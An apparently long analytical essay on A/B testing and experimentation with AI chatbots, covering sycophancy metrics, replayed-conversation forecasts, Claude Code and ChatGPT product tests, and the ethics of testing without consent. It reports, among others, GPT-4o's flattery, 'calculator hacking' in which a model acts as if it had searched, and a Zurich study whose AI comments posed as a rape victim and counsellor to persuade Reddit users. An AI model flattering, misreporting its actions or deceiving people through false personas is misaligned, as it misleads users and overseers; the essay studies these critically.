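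In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help if people get tired of flattery, but some could enjoy it for months. A more reliable solution is to measure sycophancy itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company did this in early A/B tests of its next main model. It graded a random sample of live answers and found sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. The similar drops suggest an offline test could have caught the problem in April if the company had used one.

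OpenAI also promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. This is sensible, because a vague impression from somebody who has spent hours with a model can point to a problem that nobody thought to measure. But it means the A/B test no longer decides the launch by itself, and the company has to use its judgement.

### Choosing what to measure

Ratings can mislead even when nobody trains a model on them, because most users never give any. In *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019), Google researchers Yildiz, Safyan and Harper studied A/B tests that use optional surveys. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 users in each arm are satisfied, so the policies are equally good. Under the old policy, 90 users answer the survey, 60% of them satisfied. The new policy prompts more users to answer, especially happy ones, so 100 satisfied and 50 dissatisfied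 users respond. Now 67% of the answers are positive, and the new policy appears 7 percentage points better. Yildiz and colleagues got the same false difference in a simulation in which 15% of users responded in one arm and 9% in the other. Statisticians can try to correct for this, but they need to know what makes people respond.

Measures of use cover every user, but they are hard to interpret. According to The Decoder's summary, the share of users who returned each day or week had become a main measure of success for ChatGPT, and in October 2025 OpenAI aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A user may return because the answers are useful, or because she now talks to the chatbot instead of to other people. OpenAI counts the second case as emotional reliance, so the same visit could count as a success on one measure and a harm on another. Usage was also hard to interpret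 when Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code in March 2026. Most users kept the new default, which looked like acceptance, but many complained that the tool had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change a month later.

The company can easily count how many people open the link in the crisis message, but opening it doesn't mean they called. Someone who closes the chatbot after reading the message may have gone to phone a friend, or the message may have put her off. The company could ask users later, but it would again face the problem of optional surveys.

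The length of a test also matters. People may use a new version more at first because it is new, or less because they were used to the old one. These novelty effects fade, but other effects, such as dependence on a chatbot, can grow. If a friendlier tone increases use by 8% in the first week and by 1% in the fourth, a one-week test exaggerates its benefit. A company can check for this by keeping the two groups separate for longer and comparing them week by week. But AI companies often replace their models before a long test can finish. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, about one every ten weeks.

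Some effects fall on people who are not in the test. If a chatbot encourages a user to stop speaking to her brother, the brother is in neither arm, and she may give the answer a good rating. People in different arms can also affect each other. Suppose policy B writes better job applications than policy A. In a test, users with B get more interviews, partly by taking them from users with A. When everyone has B, the benefit disappears because the total number of interviews is the same as before. The company could reduce this problem by assigning whole towns to one policy or the other. But it would then need far more users because people in the same town have a lot in common, just as repeated conversations by one user do.

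An average can also hide harm to a minority. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an update pleases nearly everyone but increases the share of these users who get a harmful answer from 10% to 20%. As a share of all users, that is an increase from 0.007% to 0.014%, which no average satisfaction score would reveal. Looking only at the vulnerable users would help, but each arm needs about 200 of them, which means about 280,000 users per arm. The company also has to decide in advance which groups to examine, because if it checks twenty groups and the policy has no effect on any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference by luck.

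### Replayed conversations, shadow tests and volunteers

Companies can learn some of this without giving users a different policy. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with the current model, cutting each one off after a user message, and having the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the replies for bad behaviour, and the share of bad replies is used to forecast how often the released model will misbehave. Because the messages come from real use, GPT-5.2 classed only 5.1% of these replayed conversations as evaluations, about the same as for live ones.

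Williams and colleagues tested the method on four releases of GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a problem that occurs 10 times in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7, about as often as guessing would. But when the researchers assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, their forecasts were no worse on average than the method's, because many of the rates had hardly changed.

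The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attributed most of the largest errors to technical differences between the replay and the live product, which they expect to fix. The method can't measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it omits some users, including those who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

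More importantly, a replay ends with the new model's reply. It can show how often a model flatters people, which would probably have been enough to stop the GPT-4o update, but it can't show how people respond to the flattery. A shadow test has the same limitation, because users never see the new system's answers. In both methods, the new model is also continuing a conversation that the old one shaped, from the second message on. This seems to matter little for counting bad replies, since Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early attempts to simulate several turns. It matters more for effects that build up over weeks.

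Replays are harder for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Letting an unreleased model repeat a task on live systems could cause the damage the company is trying to predict, so OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool use, a separate model shown a real and a simulated run picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

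Volunteers can provide real reactions, and they know what they agreed to. The public dataset WildChat comes from people who got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations anonymously. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations to make forecasts, which were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they replayed recent private conversations. The WildChat conversations were old, and people who know strangers may read their messages probably leave out some of their more personal problems.

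A company could also pay volunteers and randomly assign each to one of two policies for several weeks. This would be a proper A/B test, and the company could interview the volunteers about their lives as well as count their clicks. However, the result might not apply to people who would never sign up, and recruiting the 280,000 people per arm needed to study a small vulnerable group would be very expensive. The opt-in "alpha" phase that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode has a similar bias, since it attracts users interested in giving feedback.

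Employees are easier to recruit. OpenAI gave its own staff restricted access to GPT-6 Astra before making it widely available inside the company. It also paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model misbehaved, and turned the failures into new evaluations. Improving the model on those evaluations made it safer in real use. Testing with employees works well for coding agents, because staff use them for the same kind of work as many customers do. It would test the crisis message poorly, because few employees are likely to be in a crisis during the trial, and those who are may not want to tell their employer's chatbot.

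## How users have reacted to tests and changes by AI companies

Researchers who ask people about an imaginary test have to tell them about it, but users of real AI products usually discover tests by accident, if at all. Those who complain do so unprompted, and their reasons can show whether they objected to one of the versions tested, the secrecy, other customers getting something different, or random assignment itself. Many posts combine these objections. Users often can't tell whether they are complaining about a test, an untested change or a fault.

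### The forty-line plans

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a "plan mode" in which the model writes a plan for a task before it changes any code. In March 2026, a user paying $200 a month for the tool was unhappy with these plans and asked Claude about them. Claude replied that it had instructions to keep plans to 40 lines. The user also found the code for an A/B test inside the program and wrote a blog post about it.

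*Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users*, an article about the discovery, reports that the test had four variants (null, trim, cut and cap) that progressively stripped down the plans. The strictest, cap, limited plans to 40 lines, banned context and background sections and paragraphs of prose, and told the model to "delete prose, not file paths".

The Anthropic engineer who ran the test replied in a public discussion of the post. The engineer said that the instructions for plan mode had hardly changed since the version 3 models, and thought that the version 4 models could succeed with far less direction. The engineer also thought that shorter plans might stop users from hitting their rate limits, which cap use of the tool in a given period, while keeping the finished work about as good. A "few thousand" users, including the post's author, had received the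 40-line limit. The engineer had ended the test because early results showed little effect on rate limits.

The user wrote that A/B testing was not "inherently wrong", and asked for notice and a way to opt out. The complaint was therefore about the version they were given and the secrecy, not about randomization. These objections were connected, because someone who doesn't know about a test can't tell whether a bad plan comes from the test, the model's normal variation or their own instructions. Finding out was also awkward, since Anthropic's terms forbid customers to reverse-engineer the program, and the user later removed the technical details from the post.

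Anthropic would have lost less information by offering an opt-out than it may seem, because it could still have counted everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they stayed. If it counted only those who stayed, and everyone who hated short plans had left, short plans would seem better than they are. The number who left would also be a good measure of how much people disliked the plans, which rate limits don't show. The engineer acknowledged that a plan has two purposes, to keep the model on track and to give the user confidence in what it is about to do. A 40-line plan could keep the model on track but leave the user unsure what it will do.

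Other people in the discussion had objections that the hospital and pension vignettes could not have revealed. Some used Claude Code for paid work and wanted the same request to give similar results from week to week. One pointed out that a firm testing whether the tool helped its staff could no longer trust a negative result, since Anthropic might have given the staff a bad version. Another disliked A/B tests because a feature changes without warning and a colleague with the other version has no idea what you are talking about. This practical objection to unequal treatment would apply even if the two versions were equally good.

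Several users distinguished between testing how a program looks and testing what it produces. One wrote that nobody would accept an image editor that silently saved black as dark grey. Others thought the comparison naive because a language model's answers vary anyway. That is only partly right, because random variation averages out over many requests, while a 40-line limit affects every plan in the same direction.

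dkersten, another participant, called A/B testing "fine in itself" but suspected Anthropic of testing ways to save money instead of ways to improve the product. This doesn't contradict the engineer, since a plan that uses less computing power would help both the company's costs and the customer's limits. At least one person did write that users are not guinea pigs, the same image that people used about the hospital checklist. Yet even this person thought a test could be ethical if the company told users about it and let them leave. Very few of the objections were to the use of chance.

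### A pricing test that may not have been one

On April 21, 2026, Anthropic removed Claude Code from the description of its $20-a-month Pro plan, as the technology writer Ed Zitron (2026) documented in *Anthropic (Briefly) Removes Claude Code From $20-A-Month "Pro" Subscription Plan*. The pricing table now had an X next to Claude Code for Pro, while the more expensive Max plans still included Claude Code. The Decoder noted that the title of a support page had mentioned "your Pro or Max plan" on April 10 and now mentioned only Max.

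After people complained on X, Anthropic's head of growth, Amol Avasare, wrote that the company was running a test on about 2% of new sign-ups and that existing subscribers were not affected. The programmer Simon Willison did not believe the figure, because everyone he had talked to had seen the new table and the Internet Archive had already saved a copy.

His doubt was reasonable. If the website had shown the new table to a random 2% of visitors, the chance that even three people picked at random would all see it is 8 in a million. Avasare could still have been right if everyone saw the new table but only 2% of those who signed up lost Claude Code. But then the other 98% were choosing a plan from a false description, and the company could not have learned how the change affected sign-ups, because people put off by the table would have been missing from both groups. To measure that effect,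 it would have had to show the old table to visitors outside the test.

Summarizer's *A/B Testing Controversy* collects strong reactions to the pricing test from commenters on Anthropic's later account of its quality problems. One called it a "sham test" and would have preferred an honest announcement that rising costs had pushed the price from $20 to $30, so they evidently minded the dishonesty more than the money. Another said Anthropic was silently giving some users a different product from the one they had signed up for, and compared this to making 2% of Netflix customers watch full-screen advertisements in the middle of a show. If Avasare's account is accurate, the comparison fails, since the test affected only new customers. The objection to unequal treatment is still real, because two people who joined on the same day would have paid $20 for different things.

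The same commenter argued that public outcry has often been the only thing that stopped companies from treating customers badly, and that a company can avoid it by trying a hostile policy on a few people. The usual vignettes, which split people into halves, don't raise this objection to small-scale testing. A small arm does protect most customers if the policy turns out to be bad, but it also makes a bad policy less risky for the company to try. In this case the small test still drew an outcry, perhaps because the public pages changed for many people who were supposedly outside the test.

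### Faults and untested changes in the same spring

Claude Code's users had been complaining for weeks by then that the tool had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic said in April that the causes were two deliberate changes and a bug, none of them an A/B test on customers.

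| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Kind of event | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | Deliberate change | Reversed on April 7 |
| March | Gave some users shorter plans | A/B test | Engineer ended it |
| March 26 | Cleared old reasoning from idle sessions | Change with a bug in it | Fixed on April 10 |
| April 16 | Told the model to write less | Deliberate change | Reversed on April 20 |
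| April 21 | Removed Claude Code from the description of the Pro plan | A/B test, by the company's account | Pages soon restored |

Anthropic explained the lower default in a message inside the program, and users could restore the old setting with a command. The company had found that medium reasoning was only slightly less capable and much faster, and that it avoided long delays that made the program look frozen. Users objected despite the notice, but they were angrier about feeling misled. The company had said that it never intentionally made its models worse, and some users felt "gaslit" when they remembered that their earlier complaints had brought no change. The company had a point, because the model itself had not changed, but so did the users, because Anthropic had knowingly given up a little quality for speed in the product they were paying for.

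Like the plan-mode test, the instruction of April 16 made Claude write less. It limited the text between the model's actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more. Anthropic gave this instruction to everyone, whereas the test's 40-line limit had reached only a few thousand people. It is unclear which of the two made the average affected user angrier, because complaints about the April instruction are mixed up with complaints about the other changes.

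The faults looked like tests to users, because one person's Claude could be noticeably worse than another's. One of the commenters whose posts Summarizer collects asked, "Am I being A/B tested?" Another had installed the tool through a service that was still supplying an older version without the fixes, and wondered whether this meant being in "the B group". Running tests without telling people therefore creates a problem for a company even when no test is running, because users can suspect one whenever the product performs badly.

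Some users wanted more testing. One thought it was at least better to try a change on some customers than on all of them, and another recommended staged rollouts. Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for any change that might make the model less capable. During such a rollout, customers who pay the same price will temporarily get different versions, which is what others had complained about in the pricing test.

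### AI persuaders on Reddit

University researchers, not a company, ran the experiment that caused the most outrage. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion, invite others to change their minds, and award a "delta" to commenters who succeed. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people.

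The team randomly assigned each post to one of three arms. In the first, a model read only the post and wrote a reply. In the second, the model also received a second model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's earlier comments. In the third, the reply came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas in the past. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Random assignment supports comparing the arms with each other but not with humans, who choose which posts to answer and how much effort to make.

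Some of the accounts used false identities to support their arguments. One posed as a rape victim, one as a trauma counsellor, and one as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In its instructions, the team falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

The forum's moderators learned of the study in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them after collecting the data. The moderators complained to the university and told the members on April 26. In their announcement, they called the forum "a decidedly human space that rejects undisclosed AI as a core value" and said that people do not go there to be experimented on. They noted that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without involving unwitting members. Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities at Georgia Tech, told The Atlantic that the study was the worst violation of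 ethics in internet research she had seen.

Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The university's ethics commission had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The commission later gave the lead researcher a formal warning. At first the university saw no reason to block publication, because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish.

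The researchers had defended the study by arguing that people need to know how persuasive AI comments are before someone uses them for worse purposes, and that a person had checked each comment for harm. They also said that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible. That is true of the study they ran, because a Reddit comment that admits to being by an AI is a different treatment from one that claims to be by a rape victim. They could instead have recruited volunteers who knew that some of the commenters arguing with them might be AIs, though the volunteers would have been on their guard. In the Claude Code test, by contrast, Anthropic could have told users about the shorter plans without making the plans any longer.

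Hardly anyone complained that the kind of AI comment each post received was chosen at random. All three kinds broke the forum's rules, and members would surely have been angry if the researchers had used only one. The case therefore fits the view that people object to an experiment because they object to something in it. It is poor evidence that people dislike comparisons between two acceptable policies, because none of these policies was acceptable. Members did still object to being "experimented on", as well as to being deceived. People may also expect more of a university than of anonymous spammers who post AI comments for money, and a university can be held accountable.

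### Protests against changes for everyone

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from the menu for most ChatGPT users. Some users had built their work routines around GPT-4o, and others regarded it as a friend or partner. In a public question session the next day, one of them told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was wearing the skin of their dead friend. Altman announced within about a day that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He later admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o.

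Users' anger grew when the software that chose between GPT-5's models broke down for part of a day, which according to Altman made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. But users kept asking for GPT-4o after OpenAI fixed the fault, so most of them evidently wanted the old model itself. Part of what they missed may have been its flattery, which OpenAI had been trying to reduce since its failed update that April.

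OpenAI moved nearly all users off GPT-4o at once, so randomization could not have caused their objections. They objected to the new policy and to the lack of warning. Unequal treatment became an issue only when OpenAI restored GPT-4o, because free users did not get it back.

Some of the users who got GPT-4o back were protesting again by late September, after noticing that a different model was answering some of the messages they sent with GPT-4o selected. OpenAI had announced on September 2 that it would soon send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a model that reasons before answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, now explained that the system could switch models for single messages on sensitive or emotional subjects, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users complained that the company was overriding a choice they had paid for and treating adults like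 children. Many also called the switching secret. It was not entirely secret, since OpenAI had announced plans for some switching weeks earlier, but that announcement couldn't tell users when it was happening in their own conversations.

In June 2026, critics attacked Anthropic for quietly downgrading certain requests to its most capable model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Two days after the model's release, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request because of national security concerns, but it did not promise to stop rejecting or downgrading them. Secrecy seems to have been a larger part of the problem than in August 2025, when OpenAI had to bring back a model it had withdrawn.

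Giving everybody the same policy doesn't protect a company from protest, and testing first might even prevent some of it. If OpenAI had first removed GPT-4o for a random 1% of its users for two weeks, it would probably have discovered how attached some of them were before the other 99% lost it. Users in the 1% would have had good reason to ask why they had been chosen, and a newspaper might have called the test an experiment on lonely people, but the company would have harmed far fewer people.

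### Customers as "test subjects"

On November 9, 2026, The New Republic published *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (Barnes, 2026), which discussed Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public and the long document it had filed for that purpose. The subheading acknowledges that the company has made an effort to make its products safe, but says that "troubling questions remain".

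Anthropic's *S-1* is a registration statement that the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. It has about 400 pages according to Barnes and 335 according to the Associated Press, though they may have counted different parts. Ortutay (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of the pages are about risks. Anthropic warns in the filing that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that more autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without anyone intervening.

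These warnings loosely support the headline, since customers use models whose behaviour the company can't fully predict, and it learns about some problems from what happens to those customers. However, none of the warnings Ortutay quotes concerns random assignment or A/B tests. They are also weaker than admissions. A company selling shares has to list what might go wrong, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important, so it has good reason to mention even remote dangers. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic thinks its evaluations might fall behind its models, but not that they already have.

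In this loose sense, everyone who uses a new model is a test subject, even without an A/B test. Meyer and Chabris took this as a reason for companies to run more experiments. Someone who dislikes being a test subject might instead conclude that companies should release models more slowly. The headline fits either conclusion, so it should not count as evidence that people object to randomized comparisons.

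### Why protest is a biased sample of opinion

The number of angry posts about a policy depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much they dislike it. Suppose 5% of users dislike short plans, and one in 500 of them writes about it publicly. An A/B test that gives short plans to 3,000 people will annoy 150 of them and probably produce no posts. Giving short plans to 3 million people will annoy 150,000 and produce about 300 posts, even though attitudes are the same. A single post about a small test could therefore indicate stronger feeling than a hundred posts about a change for everyone, or it could be chance.

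People also can't protest against tests they don't know about. They are more likely to discover a test if one arm is noticeably bad, as the 40-line plans were for at least one user, than if they can't tell the arms apart. So almost every test that becomes public will have an arm that somebody dislikes. Even if people would hate harmless tests just as much if they knew about them, the record of protests would look as if they objected only to bad arms. The cases above therefore can't settle the dispute between Meyer's team and its critics, although at first sight they favour the critics.

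The users who protested were also unusual. The user who found the plan-mode test could read a program's code and was building a tool for displaying plans. Most of those who defended GPT-4o had used it heavily. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates how many people wanted it, because only paying customers could choose it. But even if the true share was ten times higher, the campaign to keep GPT-4o represented a small minority of ChatGPT's users. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that minority could still include more than a million people, and some of them were very unhappy.

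People who benefit from a change rarely campaign for it. If OpenAI routed someone in a crisis to a more careful model, that person may never have noticed the switch, and would have had little reason to post about it if they had. The complaints came from people whose conversations the routing had interrupted, some of whom were in no danger. A company that counted posts would conclude that the routing did only harm. Counting posts can also miss objections, because some customers cancel without explaining why and others never learn what the company did.

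Protests are still better than ratings for some purposes. They reveal objections that researchers had not thought to ask about, such as the worry that a test spoils a firm's own evaluation of a tool. They can also change decisions. A small number of determined users got GPT-4o back in about a day, and the Zurich team gave up a finished study.

To learn what its users think, a company would have to survey a random sample of them, including people from every arm of a test. It could also measure the A/B effect in real life. For example, it could introduce short plans for everyone as an ordinary change in some randomly chosen regions, run an A/B test of short plans in the others, and tell users in each region what it was doing. If people who got short plans in the test complained or cancelled more often than people who got them as an ordinary change, the difference would be due to the test, not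 the plans.

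## The argument that a test is permissible when both policies are

Even if such a study found that users resent being tested, it would not show that their resentment is justified. Meyer's claim that the reaction is a mistake needs an ethical argument. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer observed that managers, doctors and lawmakers constantly introduce new practices, and that no regulator could demand evidence for most of them in advance. She concluded that responsible innovators should keep testing what they do, and that testing is sometimes a moral duty. In her reply to critics, she returned to the example of the chief executive's letter about retirement savings. If the executive may send everyone either the old letter or the new one on a hunch, nobody should be outraged when she randomly sends each letter to half of the staff to learn which one helps them.

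Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The company may give everyone policy A without asking for consent.
2. The company may give everyone policy B without asking for consent.
3. Each person in the test gets only A or B, and the test adds no risk of its own.
4. Assigning people to A or B by chance wrongs no one.
5. The knowledge gained is worth having.

Therefore, the company may test A against B without asking for consent.

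The letter example supplies premises 1 and 2. The argument needs the other premises because two acceptable policies don't always make an acceptable mixture. For example, it is acceptable for a country to have everyone drive on the left or everyone drive on the right, but not to assign drivers to a side at random.

Meyer limited the argument to low-risk tests. She thought a company could skip consent if asking would spoil the result, but not just because asking is inconvenient. She also excluded tests of scientific questions unrelated to the company's dealings with its users, and tests meant to find ways to get more money out of them.

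### May the company give everyone either policy?

Some survey comments suggested that people may approve of a policy only because they wrongly think someone has proved that it works. If they learned that the hospital director was guessing that the posters would work, they might no longer think he was entitled to hang them everywhere.

This undermines premises 1 and 2, but it doesn't make the test worse than the untested policy. If the director shouldn't act on a guess, hanging posters in every room is at least as objectionable as comparing them with badges. Perhaps he should test the idea on a few people first, as drug companies must. A company may give an untested drug to volunteers who know that it is untested, even though nobody may give it to every patient. A test can therefore be permissible even when premises 1 and 2 are false, as long as something else, such as consent, justifies it.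 Meyer thought that early tests on small groups were probably a good idea for some innovations besides drugs, though testing everything would bring the world to a standstill.

Some policies are wrong regardless of a test's results. Meyer's example is Facebook adjusting its News Feed to swing an election. Facebook should not do this, even though it would be interesting to know how well it works. By the same standard, the argument does not support OkCupid's test of false match scores.

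Premises 1 and 2 can also become false while a test is running. The chatbot company may give everyone the longer crisis message only while it lacks good evidence that the shorter one gets more people to the helpline. Once it has that evidence, it can't justify giving some users the longer message by saying that it could have given that message to everyone. Collins, in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, notes that trials often have rules for stopping early when one arm does much better or worse. Without a comparison group, a company may never find out that it should stop using a policy.

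### What the test adds

Whether a test adds risk depends on the alternative. Meyer compared testing with giving everyone an untested policy. But if the company would otherwise have left everyone on the old policy, the test exposes half of its users to B when they would have avoided it. This matters less than it seems to, because a company that may give B to everyone may also give it to half of them. However, if the company would never dare to launch B for everyone, premise 2 is probably false.

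People can also lose some privacy in a test, even if the company collects no new kind of data. In *Privacy and A/B Experiments*, the computer scientist Felten (2015) imagined a social network called Wo, whose users can only set their status to Happy or Sad. By observing them, Wo may notice that Alice and Bob are often sad at the same time. This could be because Bob's mood affects Alice's or because they live in the same rainy town. If Wo sometimes tells Alice that Bob is sad when he isn't, and then checks her status, it starts to learn how easily it can change her mood. Alice has no way of knowing that Wo is learning this. Felten thought that Facebook's emotion study had similarly taught the company something about individual users, but very little about each one.

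A chatbot company could learn more, because some people talk to a chatbot every day for months. How much more depends on the test's design. If each user gets one version throughout, the company learns the average effect but almost nothing about how any one person would have reacted to the other version. If the software chooses a version separately for each conversation, the company can gradually learn that Alice in particular buys more when the chatbot praises her. A company that only wants the average can delete the individual results.

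Companies also make secret changes for everyone, which weakens secrecy as an objection to testing. A fair comparison is between a secret test and a secret change, not an announced one. Still, a change that reaches everyone is easier to notice, because users can compare their experiences. In a test, someone with the worse version may find that nobody else has the problem. In *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, Dickinson (2024) describes how varied and rapidly changing interfaces make it harder for victims of online fraud to sue as a group. An honest company that shows its customers many versions could create the same difficulty for them.

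Tests can also make a tool unpredictable, which some of Claude Code's professional users disliked. A test may change the tool and then change it back, while a permanent change disrupts their work only once. But a test can also reduce risk by exposing fewer people to a bad policy and making the harm easier to detect.

Premise 3 is therefore rarely true if "no added risk" means none at all. For most tests, the added risk is small, and the company can reduce it. But the argument then depends on whether the knowledge gained justifies that risk. If premises 1 to 4 were strictly true, a test would be permissible even if the company learned nothing from it, because it would harm and wrong nobody.

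### Unequal treatment and using people as means

Critics of randomized trials of cash payments to poor households have made the most detailed case against random assignment. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* (Howard, Balen and Widerquist, 2022) cites the scholar Stéphane Baele's objection that randomization treats equal people unequally. If two households are equally poor, it is hard to justify giving money to only one. The paper also cites a Kenyan study in which the well-being of people who got no money fell four times as much as recipients' well-being rose.

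In that comparison, some people got money and others got none, and those who missed out knew about it. People have much less reason for envy when they get one of two crisis messages that nobody can rank. Assigning policies by lottery also treats people equally in one respect, because everyone has the same chance of each policy. This isn't true when a manager gives the better version to favoured customers.

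The objection is much stronger when a policy is fair only if everyone has it. A teacher may give a class two or three hours for an exam, but may not give a random half of the class the extra hour and then grade everyone together. An AI company could do something similar by giving some students or job applicants a better writing assistant than their competitors get. Each version might be fine if everyone had it, but the company would still wrong the people who got the worse one.

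Meyer's (2019) slides list three conditions that rule out many such cases: there should be equipoise, or real uncertainty about which arm is better; the right choice should not depend on personal preference; and any temporary inequality should be acceptable. The exam fails the last condition. The choice between a mastectomy and a lumpectomy fails the preference condition, even if doctors are uncertain which works better.

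Critics also object that a test uses people as a means to knowledge. The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means. Howard and colleagues report Baele's view that a study treats its participants this way if it is unrelated to their lives and offers them no benefit. Meyer accepted this criticism of the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. She thought a company's test of its own practice was different, because the people who take the small risk come from the group that benefits from the answer.

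However, people in that group do not necessarily benefit. Suppose that 10,000 people a month see the crisis message, and that 10% of them open the helpline link after one version and 12% after the other, but nobody knows which version does better. A company that guesses will be right half the time, so an average of 13,200 people will open the link over a year. If the company instead spends the first month on a test, with 5,000 people seeing each version, and then gives everyone the better one, about 14,300 will. A test of that size would almost always identify the better message.

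All of the extra 1,100 people come from the last eleven months. Users in the first month have an 11% chance of opening the link on average, the same as if the company had guessed, so on average the test neither harms nor helps them. An employee who gets a savings letter this year will probably get a better one next year, but someone in a crisis may see the message only once.

In *Ethical Culture Clashes in Social Media Research*, Grimmelmann (2015) answered Rudder's defence of the OkCupid test by arguing that the interests of particular users and of users in general are different kinds of moral interest. Doctors face the same conflict between current and future patients, and he thought informed consent helps to resolve it by asking people to accept a risk for the sake of others. This is a good argument for consent when participants bear a real risk, but it is weaker for the crisis message,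 where the company asks nobody to give anything up. Someone who thinks it is wrong to use people without permission even when they lose nothing by it will still reject premise 4, despite the numbers above.

### Who benefits from the knowledge

The law professor Ryan Calo, responding to Meyer and Chabris, pointed out that firms sometimes experiment to find out how much they can extract from their customers. Meyer answered that she had never meant to defend such tests. They are hard to recognize, since companies often have several motives at once. Yarkoni (2014), in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, quotes Facebook's explanation that it ran the emotion study to investigate the common worry that friends' cheerful posts make people feel left out, and because it was concerned that gloomy posts might lead people to avoid Facebook.

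The worry about cheerful posts was a good reason for a test. According to Meyer, several years of observational research had produced contradictory results. Some studies suggested that cheerful posts made readers unhappy with their own lives, others that gloomy posts spread gloom, and others that neither had much effect. Only Facebook could run an experiment large enough to settle the question. Meyer thought that ignoring evidence of possible harm would have treated users worse than studying it.

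But a company that controls the research can also withhold the results. Grimmelmann noted that Facebook has an interest in research that refutes claims that its product is bad for people. Mollen's *LLMs beyond the lab* (2025) includes the growing privatization of knowledge about AI among the ethical problems of testing language models in real use. Meyer did not think a company must always change its practice after a test. But she thought a company that keeps a practice despite important results should sometimes at least tell users what it found, especially if it had not asked for their consent.

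The knowledge can be worth having even if the company never publishes it, since adopting the better crisis message still helps people. It can also be worth having when the motive is commercial, because a cheaper way to run a chatbot may mean lower prices or higher usage limits. It is more useful to ask what the company would do with each possible result. If users would be glad to have the company act on any of them, premise 5 holds. But if one result would lead the company to act against users' interests, the knowledge may be worth having only for the company.

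### Grimmelmann's case against the experiments

Grimmelmann (2015) argued in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* that Facebook and OkCupid had manipulated people's surroundings to study their reactions, as university psychologists do, but without informed consent or the approval of an institutional review board, a committee that checks research on human subjects. University psychologists would normally need both. In *Illegal, Immoral, and Mood-Altering*, he wrote that companies may run experiments but must do so ethically, which he took to require both consent and board approval.

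Grimmelmann did not accept that users had already consented by agreeing to the terms of service. In *As Flies to Wanton Boys* (2014), he called that agreement a legal fiction that makes online business easier. Facebook's policy mentioned testing and research in general terms but did not describe the procedure or its risks, or offer a way to refuse. According to AcaWiki's summary of his article *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, he also objected that Facebook had included minors without telling their parents, and that nobody told the subjects about the study afterwards.

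Many people in the technology industry found these complaints bizarre, because Facebook was always adjusting the News Feed. Grimmelmann replied that this shows only how little we have come to expect of Facebook. Felten answered that a chef who often cuts things with a knife isn't therefore entitled to cut up anything he likes. Whether a particular test is justified depends on what the company is testing, not on how often it runs tests or changes its algorithm.

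Grimmelmann and Meyer are closer on this point than they seem. Both thought that Facebook's ordinary practices deserved more suspicion than they got. Meyer saw this as a reason to study those practices. Grimmelmann wrote that the scandal was our low standards for Facebook and other companies that manipulate people, not the study itself. He hoped the episode would draw attention to how companies invisibly personalize what people see.

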